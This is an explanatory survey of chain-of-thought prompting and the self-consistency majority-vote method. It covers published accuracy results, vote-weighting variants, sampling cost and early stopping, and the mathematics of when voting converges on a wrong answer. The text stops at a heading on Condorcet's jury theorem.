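# Self-Consistency and the Robustness of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning

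## What is chain-of-thought reasoning, and what would make it robust?

Self-consistency is a method for getting more reliable answers from a large language model, a program that continues text using patterns learned from a large amount of other text. The user has the model write several worked solutions to the same problem and keeps the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as an addition to chain-of-thought prompting, which was then new.

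A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its final answer. Prompts (the text given to the model) had usually contained a few solved examples, each a question followed directly by its answer, and then the new question. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) changed only the examples, writing out the steps between each question and its answer. They used the same eight hand-written demonstrations (examples with a question, steps and an answer) for nearly all of their arithmetic tests.

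In one of their problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more, and the model must work out how many it has now. When the examples it was given showed only answers, the model replied 27. When they also showed the reasoning, it wrote out the steps 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that a plain instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can also lead a model to write out its reasoning.

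The gains were large on problems that took several steps. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) rose from 17.9% correct without a chain to 56.9% with one. On problems that need a single operation, the same model scored 94.1% either way. Small models mostly got worse. A GPT model with 6.7 billion parameters fell from 4.0% to 2.4% on GSM8K, and Wei and colleagues describe the chains of small models as fluent but illogical. These results are dated, since the models are from 2022 or earlier, but one of their side experiments still helps to explain what the chain does.

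They tested whether something simpler than written reasoning would work as well, using LaMDA, another Google model, with 137 billion parameters. It scored 6.5% on GSM8K when the demonstrations gave only answers and 14.3% when they included chains of thought. When a row of dots replaced the steps, so that the model produced extra tokens without any reasoning in them, it scored 6.4%. When the reasoning came after the answer, it scored 6.1%. So the steps had to be in words and had to come before the answer. The second condition makes sense given how a language model produces text.

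### One token at a time

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything in the text so far, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

$$P(x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid x_1 \ldots x_{i-1})$$

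Some rule then picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

In the apple problem, the model first writes "23 − 20 =" and then "3", which becomes part of the input. Once it has written "3 + 6 =", it only has to do a one-digit addition, and both numbers are in the text. A model that answers directly has to get from the question to the final number without writing anything down. A chain that comes after the answer cannot help, because the answer is already fixed.

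The rule that picks the token is the decoding method. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, write it as

$$\tilde{y}_t = \arg\max_{v} \log p_\theta(y_t = v \mid c;\, \tilde{y}_{<t})$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $\tilde{y}_{<t}$ is what the model has written so far. In principle the same prompt gives the same chain each time.

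Sampling draws the next token at random, in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The network's raw output is a score $u_l$ for each token $l$. At temperature $t$ the probability of that token is

$$p(l) = \frac{\exp(u_l/t)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(u_{l'}/t)}$$

Suppose that after "23 − 20 =" only three tokens are in play: the correct "3" with a score of 4, "13" with a score of 2, and "43" (the two numbers added) with a score of 1. The scores are invented, but the formula turns them into these probabilities:

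| Temperature | "3" | "13" | "43" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.0% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 84.4% | 11.4% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 62.9% | 23.1% | 14.0% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "3" approaches 1 and sampling becomes greedy decoding. Higher temperatures spread the probability more evenly across tokens, so the model samples wrong tokens more often.

For open-ended writing, Holtzman and colleagues found in 2019 that always favoring high-probability text made GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, repeat itself in loops, while sampling from the unaltered probabilities produced incoherent text. Lowering the temperature improved quality but reduced variety. For arithmetic, Wei and colleagues used greedy decoding, which seems suited to problems with one right answer. Wang and colleagues instead sampled at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the model, because they wanted different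 lines of reasoning that reached the same answer.

### How one slip reaches the answer

Suppose the model samples "13" after "23 − 20 =". The rest of the chain continues from 13. The cafeteria buys 6 more, so 13 + 6 = 19 and the answer is 19. This answer is wrong, even though every step after the subtraction is correct. The decoding procedure never deletes a token it has already produced. The model can write later that an earlier line was mistaken, but unless it does, it continues from the mistake.

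Wei and colleagues print a real case. Jill earns $20 an hour as a teacher and $30 an hour as a cheerleading coach, and works 50 weeks a year, 35 hours a week at the first job and 15 at the second. LaMDA correctly worked out 50 × 35 = 1,750 hours of teaching. For the coaching it wrote 15 × 30 = 450 hours, having picked up the hourly wage where the number of weeks belonged. The right figure is 750. From there the plan was sound, hours times wage for each job and then the sum, but it ran on 450. (The model also got the last sum wrong. It gave $36,500, where its own figures make $48,500 and the correct salary is $57,500.)

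Longer chains leave more room for error. If each of eight steps has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, and no later step corrects a mistake, the whole chain will be correct about two times in three. Real steps are hardly independent, and *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) cites earlier work on a "snowball" effect, in which an early error grows as later steps build on it.

Many wrong chains, however, contain more than a small slip. When Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions, they judged 46% to be almost correct: 8% had only a calculation error, 16% a misplaced number like Jill's, and 22% a single missing step. The other 54% needed substantial rewriting, mostly because of errors in interpreting the question. A second attempt is presumably more likely to fix a misplaced number than a misinterpretation. Their analysis can't test this, because greedy decoding yields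 only one chain per prompt, and nobody can tell from one chain whether an error was an accident or one the model would make nearly every time.

### Four things "robust" can mean

A score on a fixed set of questions measures how often a model answered those questions correctly, with a particular wording and decoding method. According to *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026), researchers have recently argued that such accuracy alone overstates how reliable the models are. Robustness is the name for what people want beyond accuracy, and it covers at least four properties, some of which a model can have without the others.

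The answer may survive resampling. Here the prompt stays exactly as it is, the temperature is above zero, and the model answers again and again. Each final answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ has some probability of coming up, which is the total over all the chains $r$ that end in it:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid x)$$

Together, these probabilities form the answer distribution. There are too many possible chains to add up, so in practice one samples some and counts their answers. If seven chains out of ten end in 9, two in 19 and one in 27, the agreement (the share of chains that end in the most frequent answer) is 70%. Lowering the temperature raises agreement by making a model repeat itself, but this does not make its answers right. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) points out that greedy decoding trivially gives almost perfect consistency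 but often produces poor solutions.

Robustness can also mean that the answer survives harmless rewording. "Out of 23 apples the cafeteria used 20 for lunch, then bought another 6" should still lead to 9. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) define consistency as behaviour that stays the same when the input changes but its meaning does not. A model that completes "Seinfeld originally aired on" with NBC and "Seinfeld premiered on" with ABC is inconsistent. They measure correctness separately, because a program that always gives the most common answer for a type of question is perfectly consistent even when it is wrong. In *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024) use a slightly different measure, the probability that a model is right on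 both of two paraphrases or wrong on both. A model that answers 19 to one version of the apple problem and 27 to the other is consistent by this measure, because both answers are wrong, but inconsistent by Elazar and colleagues' definition.

Robustness can also mean that a method still works when the demonstrations change but the question stays the same, which is the sense Wei and colleagues had in mind when they called their method robust. Three of them wrote chains for the same eight examples in their own styles, and LaMDA scored 14.3%, 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K, all well above the 6.5% it scored without chains. Accuracy varied much more on a toy task about whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it, from 71.4% with one author's demonstrations to 99.6% with another's, where guessing gives 50%. For reversing a list of five items, two co-authors tried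 and failed to write demonstrations that worked, while a third wrote some that led to perfect accuracy.

A tougher requirement is that mistakes or irrelevant material in the prompt not change the answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) separates changes of surface form from changes to the surrounding context. Among the context changes, it distinguishes plausible but irrelevant sentences from extra on-topic material that the solution does not need. A sentence about the cafeteria's 14 tables would be the first kind. None of these changes affects the correct answer, so a tester can compare accuracy on clean and altered prompts, and the drop is the robustness gap. Mistakes are harder to test. A wrong sum in a demonstration doesn't change the correct answer to the new question, but a wrong figure in the question itself does, so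 the tester has to decide whether the model should follow the figure or object to it.

The disturbance can also be in the chain instead of the prompt. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) stops reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, partway through and alters what they have written. Some alterations only rephrase the chain, while others add irrelevant information, a faulty step or an invented mathematical fact.

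It calls those last alterations "adversarial", but an adversary in the full sense chooses inputs to make the model fail. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions two ways of doing this: hiding harmful instructions in text that looks innocent, and using optimisation to search for prompts that break the model. If a model fails on one rewording in a hundred, a tester who picks rewordings at random will report 99% accuracy. But an attacker who can try 300 rewordings and keep whichever one fails will find a failure about 95% of the time, if the trials are independent. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a model resists attack, so studies of attacks usually report the attack success rate, the share of manipulated inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output.

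Here, "self-consistency" refers only to Wang and colleagues' procedure of sampling several chains from one unchanged prompt and counting their answers. Other papers use the term for a property a model might have, which belongs with the topic of rewording. Chen and colleagues call a model "self-consistent" if it gives equivalent answers to equivalent prompts, and Pres and colleagues use the word for coherent behaviour across different inputs, including paraphrases.

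### Right answers, wrong reasons

All four properties concern the final answer, not the quality of the reasoning. A model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning. LaMDA was asked how many of 36 sunbathing penguins are left after a third go for a swim and another third go into a cave to eat. It worked out that 12 went swimming and 12 went into the cave, then gave the correct answer, 12, without subtracting anything. Among 50 correct GSM8K solutions, Wei and colleagues found two that reached the answer by chance according to their main text, or one according to their appendix. A model can also reason correctly and then give the wrong answer. Asked what one waits alongside in a reception area, LaMDA reasoned that it must be people, then chose the letter for "hotels".

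Even a chain with no errors may not show how the model got to its answer. Pres and colleagues stress that a written chain isn't guaranteed to match the process that produced the decision, and Wei and colleagues left open whether the network is "reasoning" at all. A chain can therefore be unsound or unfaithful to that process, and a careful reader checking the text line by line can detect only the unsoundness.

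A correct answer is stronger evidence of correct reasoning on some kinds of question than on others. Grade-school math problems, such as those in GSM8K, ask for a number that is hard to guess. A typical problem describes a house bought for $80,000 and given $50,000 of repairs that raise its value by 150%, then asks for the profit. Competition math problems also usually have a definite answer, but finding the method is a large part of the work. Graduate-level multiple-choice questions test specialist knowledge of the sciences, but they list the correct answer among the options, so a model guessing at random among four options would be right about 25% of the time. Commonsense questions rely on everyday knowledge, such as whether a pear would sink in water, and many need only a yes or no. Wei and colleagues thought a model was much more likely to reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning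 on these questions, and on multiple choice generally.

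## How does self-consistency work, and what did the first experiments show?

Wang and colleagues replaced the single greedy chain, in which one slip can decide the answer, with several sampled ones. Their procedure needs no training and no second model:

1. Give the model the usual chain-of-thought demonstrations, followed by the new question.
2. Sample $m$ outputs from this one prompt. Each output $i$ consists of a chain $r_i$ and a final answer $a_i$.
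3. Extract the answers. Every demonstration ends with a sentence that begins "The answer is", and the model mostly copies this pattern, so a short program can pick out the first number after those words (or the whole phrase, for commonsense questions).
4. Return the answer that occurs most often:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if output $i$ ends in the answer $a$ and 0 if it doesn't, so the sum counts the votes for $a$ and doesn't depend on the text of the chains.

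One of their examples comes from GSM8K. Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the model must work out how far he rode between them. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40, ignoring the last 15 miles. One sampled chain computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at 60 − 15 = 45 miles, then computed 45 − 20 = 25. These two chains share no line of arithmetic, but in step 4 they count as two votes for 25.

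Wang and colleagues print only those two sampled chains, both correct, and don't give the full count. Suppose ten chains had ended in 25 four times, 40 three times, 45 twice and 5 once. The method would return 25, even though six of the ten chains ended in other answers.

### Why counting answers adds up chains

An answer's probability in the answer distribution is a total over chains, and sampling draws each chain about as often as its probability warrants. The share of samples that end in an answer therefore estimates the whole total:

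$$\hat{p}(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a) \;\approx\; \sum_{r} P(r, a \mid x)$$

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, analyse the vote share in this way, as a Monte Carlo estimate, which means one made from random draws. (Strictly, it estimates the distribution at the sampling settings in use. Wang and colleagues set the temperature below 1 and, for three of their four models, allowed only the 40 most probable tokens at each step.)

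Some invented probabilities show how this can change the answer. Suppose one chain that ends in 40 has a probability of 10%, eight different chains that end in 25 have 5% each, and the rest is spread thinly over other answers. A search for the single most probable chain returns 40. But the answer 25 has a total probability of 40%, so a vote over enough samples returns 25.

The probabilities are not guaranteed to follow this pattern. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct chains, however varied, tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do, because a hard problem has several routes to its one right answer while mistakes lead to many different answers.

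The estimate improves slowly as samples accumulate. Zhou and colleagues give the expected squared error of the vote share as $p(1-p)/m$, where $p$ is the model's probability of producing the answer and $m$ is the number of samples. If $p$ is 50%, the share will typically be off by about 16 percentage points with ten samples and by 8 with forty. They separate this from a second error, the gap between the model's probability for an answer and the truth, which does not change with the number of samples.

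### The experiments of 2022

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three Google models, LaMDA, PaLM and the much smaller UL2 (20 billion parameters), and on two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. They sampled 40 chains per question, took the most common final answer, repeated the procedure ten times and averaged the accuracies. The baseline was one greedy chain from the same prompt.

The tests included two collections of arithmetic word problems, GSM8K and MultiArith. They also included CommonsenseQA, which is multiple-choice, and StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions such as whether Prozac could treat the Great Depression. In two symbolic tasks, the test problems were harder than the examples the model was shown. The examples had two words or two coin flips, but the model then had to join the last letters of four words or follow a coin through four flips. The table lists the percentage accuracy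 of the greedy chain first, then that of the vote.

| Model | GSM8K | MultiArith | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | 4.1 → 7.3 | 10.7 → 15.0 | 51.4 → 55.7 | 53.3 → 54.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 50.4 → 50.5 |
| LaMDA | 17.1 → 27.7 | 51.8 → 75.7 | 57.9 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 67.8 | 8.2 → 8.2 | 72.4 → 73.5 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 14.6 → 23.4 | 59.5 → 82.7 | 46.6 → 54.9 | 56.7 → 61.7 | 7.8 → 10.0 | 71.4 → 75.9 |
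| PaLM | 56.5 → 74.4 | 94.7 → 99.3 | 79.0 → 80.7 | 75.3 → 81.6 | 65.8 → 70.8 | 88.2 → 91.2 |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1 → 78.0 | 96.2 → 100.0 | 79.0 → 81.5 | 73.4 → 79.8 | 70.4 → 73.4 | 99.0 → 99.5 |

(The greedy scores differ slightly from those that Wei and colleagues had published for the same models.)

The most prominent result was on GSM8K, where self-consistency raised PaLM's score from 56.5% to 74.4%. The best earlier score was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 trained on problems like those in the test and paired with a second trained model that checked its solutions. PaLM with self-consistency beat that score using eight worked examples in the prompt.

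Wang and colleagues remark that the gains grow with model size. This holds on GSM8K, but on MultiArith LaMDA gained 24 points and PaLM fewer than 5, because PaLM had only about 5 points left to gain. The share of errors that voting removed is more informative because it accounts for this limit. For PaLM, that share was 41% on GSM8K, about a quarter on StrategyQA and only 8% on CommonsenseQA. The gain on CommonsenseQA was small even though PaLM had room to improve, probably because its samples kept repeating most of the wrong answers.

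Voting didn't help UL2 on the symbolic tasks, which it seems unable to do. Its greedy chains never joined four letters correctly, and voting left the score at zero because a vote can only choose among answers the chains produce. On coin flips, UL2 scored at chance level both before and after voting.

These scores are now out of date, and the room for improvement on GSM8K soon shrank. In late 2023, *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues) reported that PaLM 2-L, PaLM's successor, scored 85.7% on GSM8K with greedy decoding and 90.4% with a vote over eight samples. On MATH, a set of competition problems, voting raised the same model's score from 30.8% to 37.9%.

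### Should some chains count for more?

A plain vote treats all chains alike. The model also assigns a probability to each chain, however, and it seems natural to give the more probable ones more weight. Wang and colleagues tried two kinds of weight. One is the full probability of the output, the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. The other corrects for length. For an output of $K$ tokens $t_1, \ldots, t_K$, it is

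$$w = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(t_k \mid x, t_1, \ldots, t_{k-1})\right)$$

which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With either weight, the winner is the answer whose chains have the largest sum. These are PaLM's accuracies in percent, with SVAMP as a further set of word problems:

| Method | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 56.5 | 94.7 | 79.0 | 79.0 |
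| Plain vote | 74.4 | 99.3 | 86.6 | 80.7 |
| Sum of length-normalised weights | 74.1 | 99.3 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| Sum of full probabilities | 59.9 | 92.2 | 76.2 | 76.2 |

The plain vote and the length-normalised sum give nearly the same results because the normalised weights are nearly equal, so summing them is almost the same as counting chains. Wang and colleagues found that correct and incorrect chains had similar weights, and took this as a sign that the model's probabilities are a poor guide to which solutions are correct.

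Full probabilities behave differently because small differences per token multiply. Take a chain of 50 tokens with an average probability of 0.90 each, and another of 60 tokens with an average of 0.88. Their normalised weights are 0.90 and 0.88, but their full probabilities differ by a factor of about eleven, so the first chain could outweigh ten like the second. There is also an objection in principle, which is that sampling already draws probable chains more often, so weighting each draw by its probability counts that probability twice. On average, an answer's score is then proportional to $\sum_r P(r, a \mid x)^2$, which favours an answer with one very probable chain over an answer that many chains share. In the invented example above, the answer 25 leads the answer 40 by four to one without this weighting, and by two to one with it.

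Another variant showed that nearly all the useful information was in how often each answer appeared. Wang and colleagues divided each answer's total weight by its number of votes, so that extra votes no longer gave it an advantage. With length-normalised weights, PaLM's score on GSM8K fell to 22.1%, far below that of a single greedy chain.

Researchers have kept looking for better ways to weight the votes. Zhou and colleagues score each answer by adding up the probabilities of the distinct chains that reach it, then discard answers with very low totals. On four sets of mathematics problems, they report matching the plain vote with at most half the samples. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) weights each vote by the model's own rating of the chain behind it, also to reduce the number of samples needed. In a broader test, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency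 Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tried 280 combinations of weighting method, dataset and model, and none beat the plain vote after statistical correction. Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. Where they differed, the weighted choice was right in 56.3% of cases, so weighting could not have raised overall accuracy by as much as one percentage point. For accuracy, at least, the 2022 result has held up well.

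### What produced the gain

Sampling forty chains takes forty times as much computation as sampling one, and perhaps any sensible way of using them would have worked as well as self-consistency. Wang and colleagues ran several comparisons that bear on this.

The simplest alternative to voting is to sample the same number of chains and keep the answer from the most probable one. With the weaker version of GPT-3, this improved on one greedy chain, but by much less than voting did, so the extra samples alone don't explain the gain from voting.

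Beam search looks for a probable text more systematically. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by one token, retains the most probable results and repeats. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions with five answer options, UL2's accuracy fell as the search widened, from 23.6% with one beam to 16.1% with ten. A vote over ten sampled chains reached 25.3%, and a vote over the ten beams reached 21.2%. The evidence from MultiArith is weaker. With ten paths, voting scored 12.3% and beam search 11.3%, but with five paths beam search was slightly ahead. UL2 was also close to guessing on AQuA throughout, so this comparison is weaker than some of the others.

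Wang and colleagues say beams do worse because they tend to be near-copies of one another. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) adds a statistical reason. It shows that self-consistency is a special case of minimum Bayes risk decoding, which speech and language researchers have used since the 1990s. Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the candidate that agrees best, on average, with the other candidates, by a measure of agreement the user chooses. In self-consistency, two outputs score 1 if their final answers match and 0 otherwise. The average is a fair estimate only if the candidates are random draws from the model's distribution, and beams are not. Bertsch and colleagues also point out that the best sampling settings Wang and colleagues tried were the ones closest to the model's unaltered probabilities. They suggest that sampling from the unaltered probabilities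 might do better still, which the 2022 experiments did not test.

One can also get different chains without any random sampling, by changing the prompt and decoding greedily each time. This tests whether forty votes are enough by themselves. The table gives LaMDA's accuracies in percent:

| Method | GSM8K | MultiArith | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy chain | 17.1 | 51.8 | 38.9 |
| Vote over 3 sets of demonstrations | 18.6 | 57.1 | 42.1 |
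| Vote over 40 orderings of the demonstrations | 19.2 | 60.9 | 42.7 |
| Vote over 40 sampled chains | 27.7 | 75.7 | 53.3 |

The last two rows each use forty votes, yet on GSM8K sampling gained 10.6 points over the single chain and reordering only 2.1. The pattern was the same for PaLM on GSM8K, where sampling reached 74.4%, forty orderings 59.6%, and forty different sets of demonstrations 58.9%. Combining sampling with varied demonstrations gave 75.4%, only a point more than sampling alone. This is the best evidence that most of the gain comes from variety in the chains themselves. When the prompt is reordered, greedy decoding mostly seems to repeat the same mistakes.

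Wang and colleagues also tested voting between pairs of different models, but the results don't show whether voting would work well among a larger group of comparable models. PaLM and LaMDA together scored 36.9% on GSM8K, far below PaLM's 56.5% alone, and Wang and colleagues conclude that weak models reduce the accuracy of strong ones. But when two models disagree, the vote is tied. If ties are broken at random, the pair's expected accuracy is exactly the average of the two models' scores, here (17.1 + 56.5)/2 = 36.8%. The other two pairs also scored within about a point of their averages, as random tie-breaking would predict for any two models.

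When the demonstrations contained only equations, voting raised LaMDA's score by just 1.5 points, from 5.0% to 6.5%. This also fits the importance of variety, because chains of bare equations are short and leave little room for different routes to the answer. When PaLM was given no demonstrations, only an instruction to reason step by step, voting raised its GSM8K score from 43.0% to 69.2%, a larger gain than with the worked examples.

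However, voting did not make the choice of demonstrations matter less. With three hand-written sets, PaLM's greedy scores on GSM8K were 56.5%, 54.6% and 54.0%. Voting raised each score by at least 16 points, to 74.4%, 72.1% and 70.4%, but the gap between the best set and the worst widened from 2.5 points to 4. Voting also helped when the demonstrations contained wrong numbers.

### Tasks where one chain was worse than none

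Earlier research had found that chain-of-thought prompting sometimes lowers accuracy. Wang and colleagues looked for this in natural language inference, where the model reads one statement and judges whether another follows from it. Told that a person on a horse jumps over a broken-down airplane, it should accept that a person is outdoors on a horse, and should say that it can't tell whether the person is training for a competition. PaLM's accuracies on three such tests, in percent, were:

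| Test | No chain | One greedy chain | Vote over sampled chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI (first round) | 69.1 | 68.8 | 78.5 |
| e-SNLI | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 |
| RTE | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 |

On e-SNLI and RTE, writing out the reasoning lowered accuracy by about five points, and voting more than made up the loss. A written chain gives the model more chances to make mistakes on questions it can often answer directly. If those mistakes vary from sample to sample, a vote removes many of them.

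The comparison sets a vote against a single direct answer. This puts the direct answer at little disadvantage, because voting could do little to improve it. If an answer is one token long, the most frequent token in a large sample is the most probable one, which greedy decoding already returns. Voting can change the result only when many different texts lead to the same answer, and chain-of-thought reasoning produces those texts.

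An answer that self-consistency corrects can still rest on bad reasoning. One of the paper's successful examples is a question about which month Florida gets the most energy from sunlight. With greedy decoding, PaLM answered December, reasoning that the Earth is closest to the Sun then. Two sampled chains reached the correct answer, June, but one relied on the claim that the Earth is closest to the Sun on June 21, and the other on the claim that Florida is closer to the Sun in June. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that models sometimes produce incorrect or nonsensical chains, and the vote does not check for them.

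### Cost, early stopping and free-form answers

Wang and colleagues name the extra computation as a limitation. Accuracy kept rising up to 40 chains, but in most cases it levelled off quickly, so they recommend starting with 5 or 10, which bring most of the gain. Other strategies also need extra computation. *Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) compared seven reasoning strategies under a common limit of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens, and self-consistency consistently performed best. Methods can still use different amounts of computation under a common limit, so *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) measured the tokens each method used and compared it with repeated sampling that used exactly as many. For models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, sampling beat two methods in which the model criticises and rewrites its own work.

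A fixed number of samples is wasteful when the first few all agree. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, introduced adaptive consistency, which checks after every sample whether the leading answer is likely to stay in front. If the leader has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, and nothing else is known about their relative chances, the probability that the leader is really the more likely of the two is

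$$\frac{\int_0^{0.5} p^{v_2}(1-p)^{v_1}\,dp}{\int_0^{1} p^{v_2}(1-p)^{v_1}\,dp}$$

Sampling stops when this probability exceeds 95%, or after 40 samples. Three votes to none give 93.8%, and four to none give 96.9%. If one sample disagrees, the leading answer needs six votes. Across 17 datasets and three models, this rule used 3.3 times fewer samples on average and lost less than 0.1% in accuracy. The saving depends on how often a model's samples agree. GPT-3.5-turbo needed 10 samples per question on average, and the smaller Vicuna-13B needed nearly 22.

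*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes later rules that use other signals. One stops sampling when all the answers in a recent window agree, another considers the chains' probabilities, and others divide a shared budget among many questions so that harder ones get more samples.

The other limitation is that votes can be counted only if a program can tell which answers match. Two summaries of a report will almost never be identical, so each would get one vote. Wang and colleagues thought the method could extend to such text if someone found a good measure of whether two outputs agree. Universal self-consistency, a method from Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, puts all the sampled responses in a new prompt and asks the model to choose the most consistent one. For a question whose answer was a list, no two responses were the same, and the model picked the one whose items appeared most often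 in the others.

Where ordinary voting is possible, the two methods performed almost equally with eight samples. PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% on GSM8K with universal self-consistency and 90.4% with ordinary voting. On TruthfulQA, where the questions are open-ended and ordinary voting is impossible, universal self-consistency raised the share of answers that an automatic judge rated truthful from 62.1% with greedy decoding to 67.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell with 16 responses in the prompt, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the model's imperfect counting and trouble with long prompts. Their method also doesn't produce a vote share, so it lacks the rough measure of confidence that ordinary voting provides because agreement and accuracy tend to rise together.

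They also calculated how well a perfect selector would do with the same eight samples. On MATH it would have scored 57.2%, compared with 37.9% for the vote. For about one problem in five, the correct answer was among the samples but the vote didn't select it. Early stopping doesn't help with these problems, because four chains that repeat the same mistake end the sampling just as quickly as four correct ones. Aggarwal and colleagues expect their method to fail wherever self-consistency fails.

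## When does a majority vote correct errors, and when does it reinforce them?

A model may repeat the same wrong answer across samples by chance, or because that answer is its most probable one. Taking more samples corrects a chance error, but when the most probable answer is wrong, it only makes the majority vote return that answer more reliably.

The $m$ samples for a fixed prompt are independent draws from the answer distribution, so by the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability $p(a)$ as $m$ grows. If one answer $a^*$ is more probable than every other, it eventually gets the most votes, so in the limit the vote is right exactly when $a^*$ is the correct answer.

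How fast this happens depends on the margin, the gap between $a^*$ and its closest rival:

$$\gamma = p(a^*) - \max_{a \neq a^*} p(a)$$

Take any one rival and follow the lead that $a^*$ has over it. A sample that ends in $a^*$ adds one to the lead, a sample that ends in the rival subtracts one, and any other sample leaves it unchanged. On average the lead grows by at least $\gamma$ per sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent terms strays from its average, puts the probability that the lead is zero or negative after $m$ samples at no more than $e^{-m\gamma^2/2}$. Adding this up over all rivals, *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) obtains, for $k$ possible answers,

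$$P(\text{vote returns } a^*) \ge 1 - (k-1)\,e^{-m\gamma^2/2}$$

The correct answer appears nowhere in this formula. It applies equally well when $a^*$ is wrong.

### Why 50% is not the threshold

Suppose that a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time. If its errors split evenly among four wrong answers, each has 15%, and the correct answer leads by 25 points. If one wrong answer has 45% and another has the remaining 15%, the correct answer trails by 5 points. These are the chances that the vote is right, with ties broken at random (the figures for large samples are approximate):

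| Errors | 1 sample | 5 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four wrong answers at 15% each | 40% | 54.9% | over 99% | over 99% |
| One wrong answer at 45%, one at 15% | 40% | 41.5% | 29% | 4% |

With a single-sample accuracy of 40%, a majority vote can therefore be almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail. A much lower accuracy can also be enough. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* describes a case where an answer wins with only 20% of the samples because the other 80% each end in a different answer.

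The failure in the bottom row takes a long time to show. With five samples the vote even does slightly better than a single sample, since a small vote mostly eliminates the 15% answer and can barely tell 45% from 40%. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) proves that the number of samples needed to find the leading answer grows as one over the square of the margin. A margin of 5 points therefore needs about 25 times as many samples as a margin of 25 points. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) gives a limit for the losing side. If the correct answer has probability $p_c$ and some wrong answer has a higher probability $p_w$, then

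$$P(\text{vote is right}) \le e^{-m(\sqrt{p_w}-\sqrt{p_c})^2}$$

If the wrong answer has a probability of 45% and the correct one 40%, this bound guarantees a success rate below 1% only after about 3,100 samples. The rate actually falls that low nearer 1,800. Someone who stops at 10 samples, as Wang and colleagues suggest, would hardly notice that majority voting eventually fails on such a question.

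In experiments, *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) found that votes settled faster where accuracy was higher and more slowly at higher temperatures. Both findings are consistent with votes settling faster when the margin is wider, since the margin is usually wide when a model is accurate and tends to narrow when sampling is more random. Temperature also affects the vote's eventual accuracy, because changing the token probabilities changes how often the model gives each answer and, presumably, sometimes which answer is most common.

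Other researchers have turned the convergence rule into guarantees that a user can check while sampling. *CITE* (2026) limits the probability of wrongly declaring an answer to be the model's most probable one, even if the user watches the results to decide when to stop. This helps save samples, but the guarantee concerns the model's answer distribution. A high-confidence vote doesn't by itself certify that the answer is correct, as *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out.

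### Condorcet's jury theorem and shared errors

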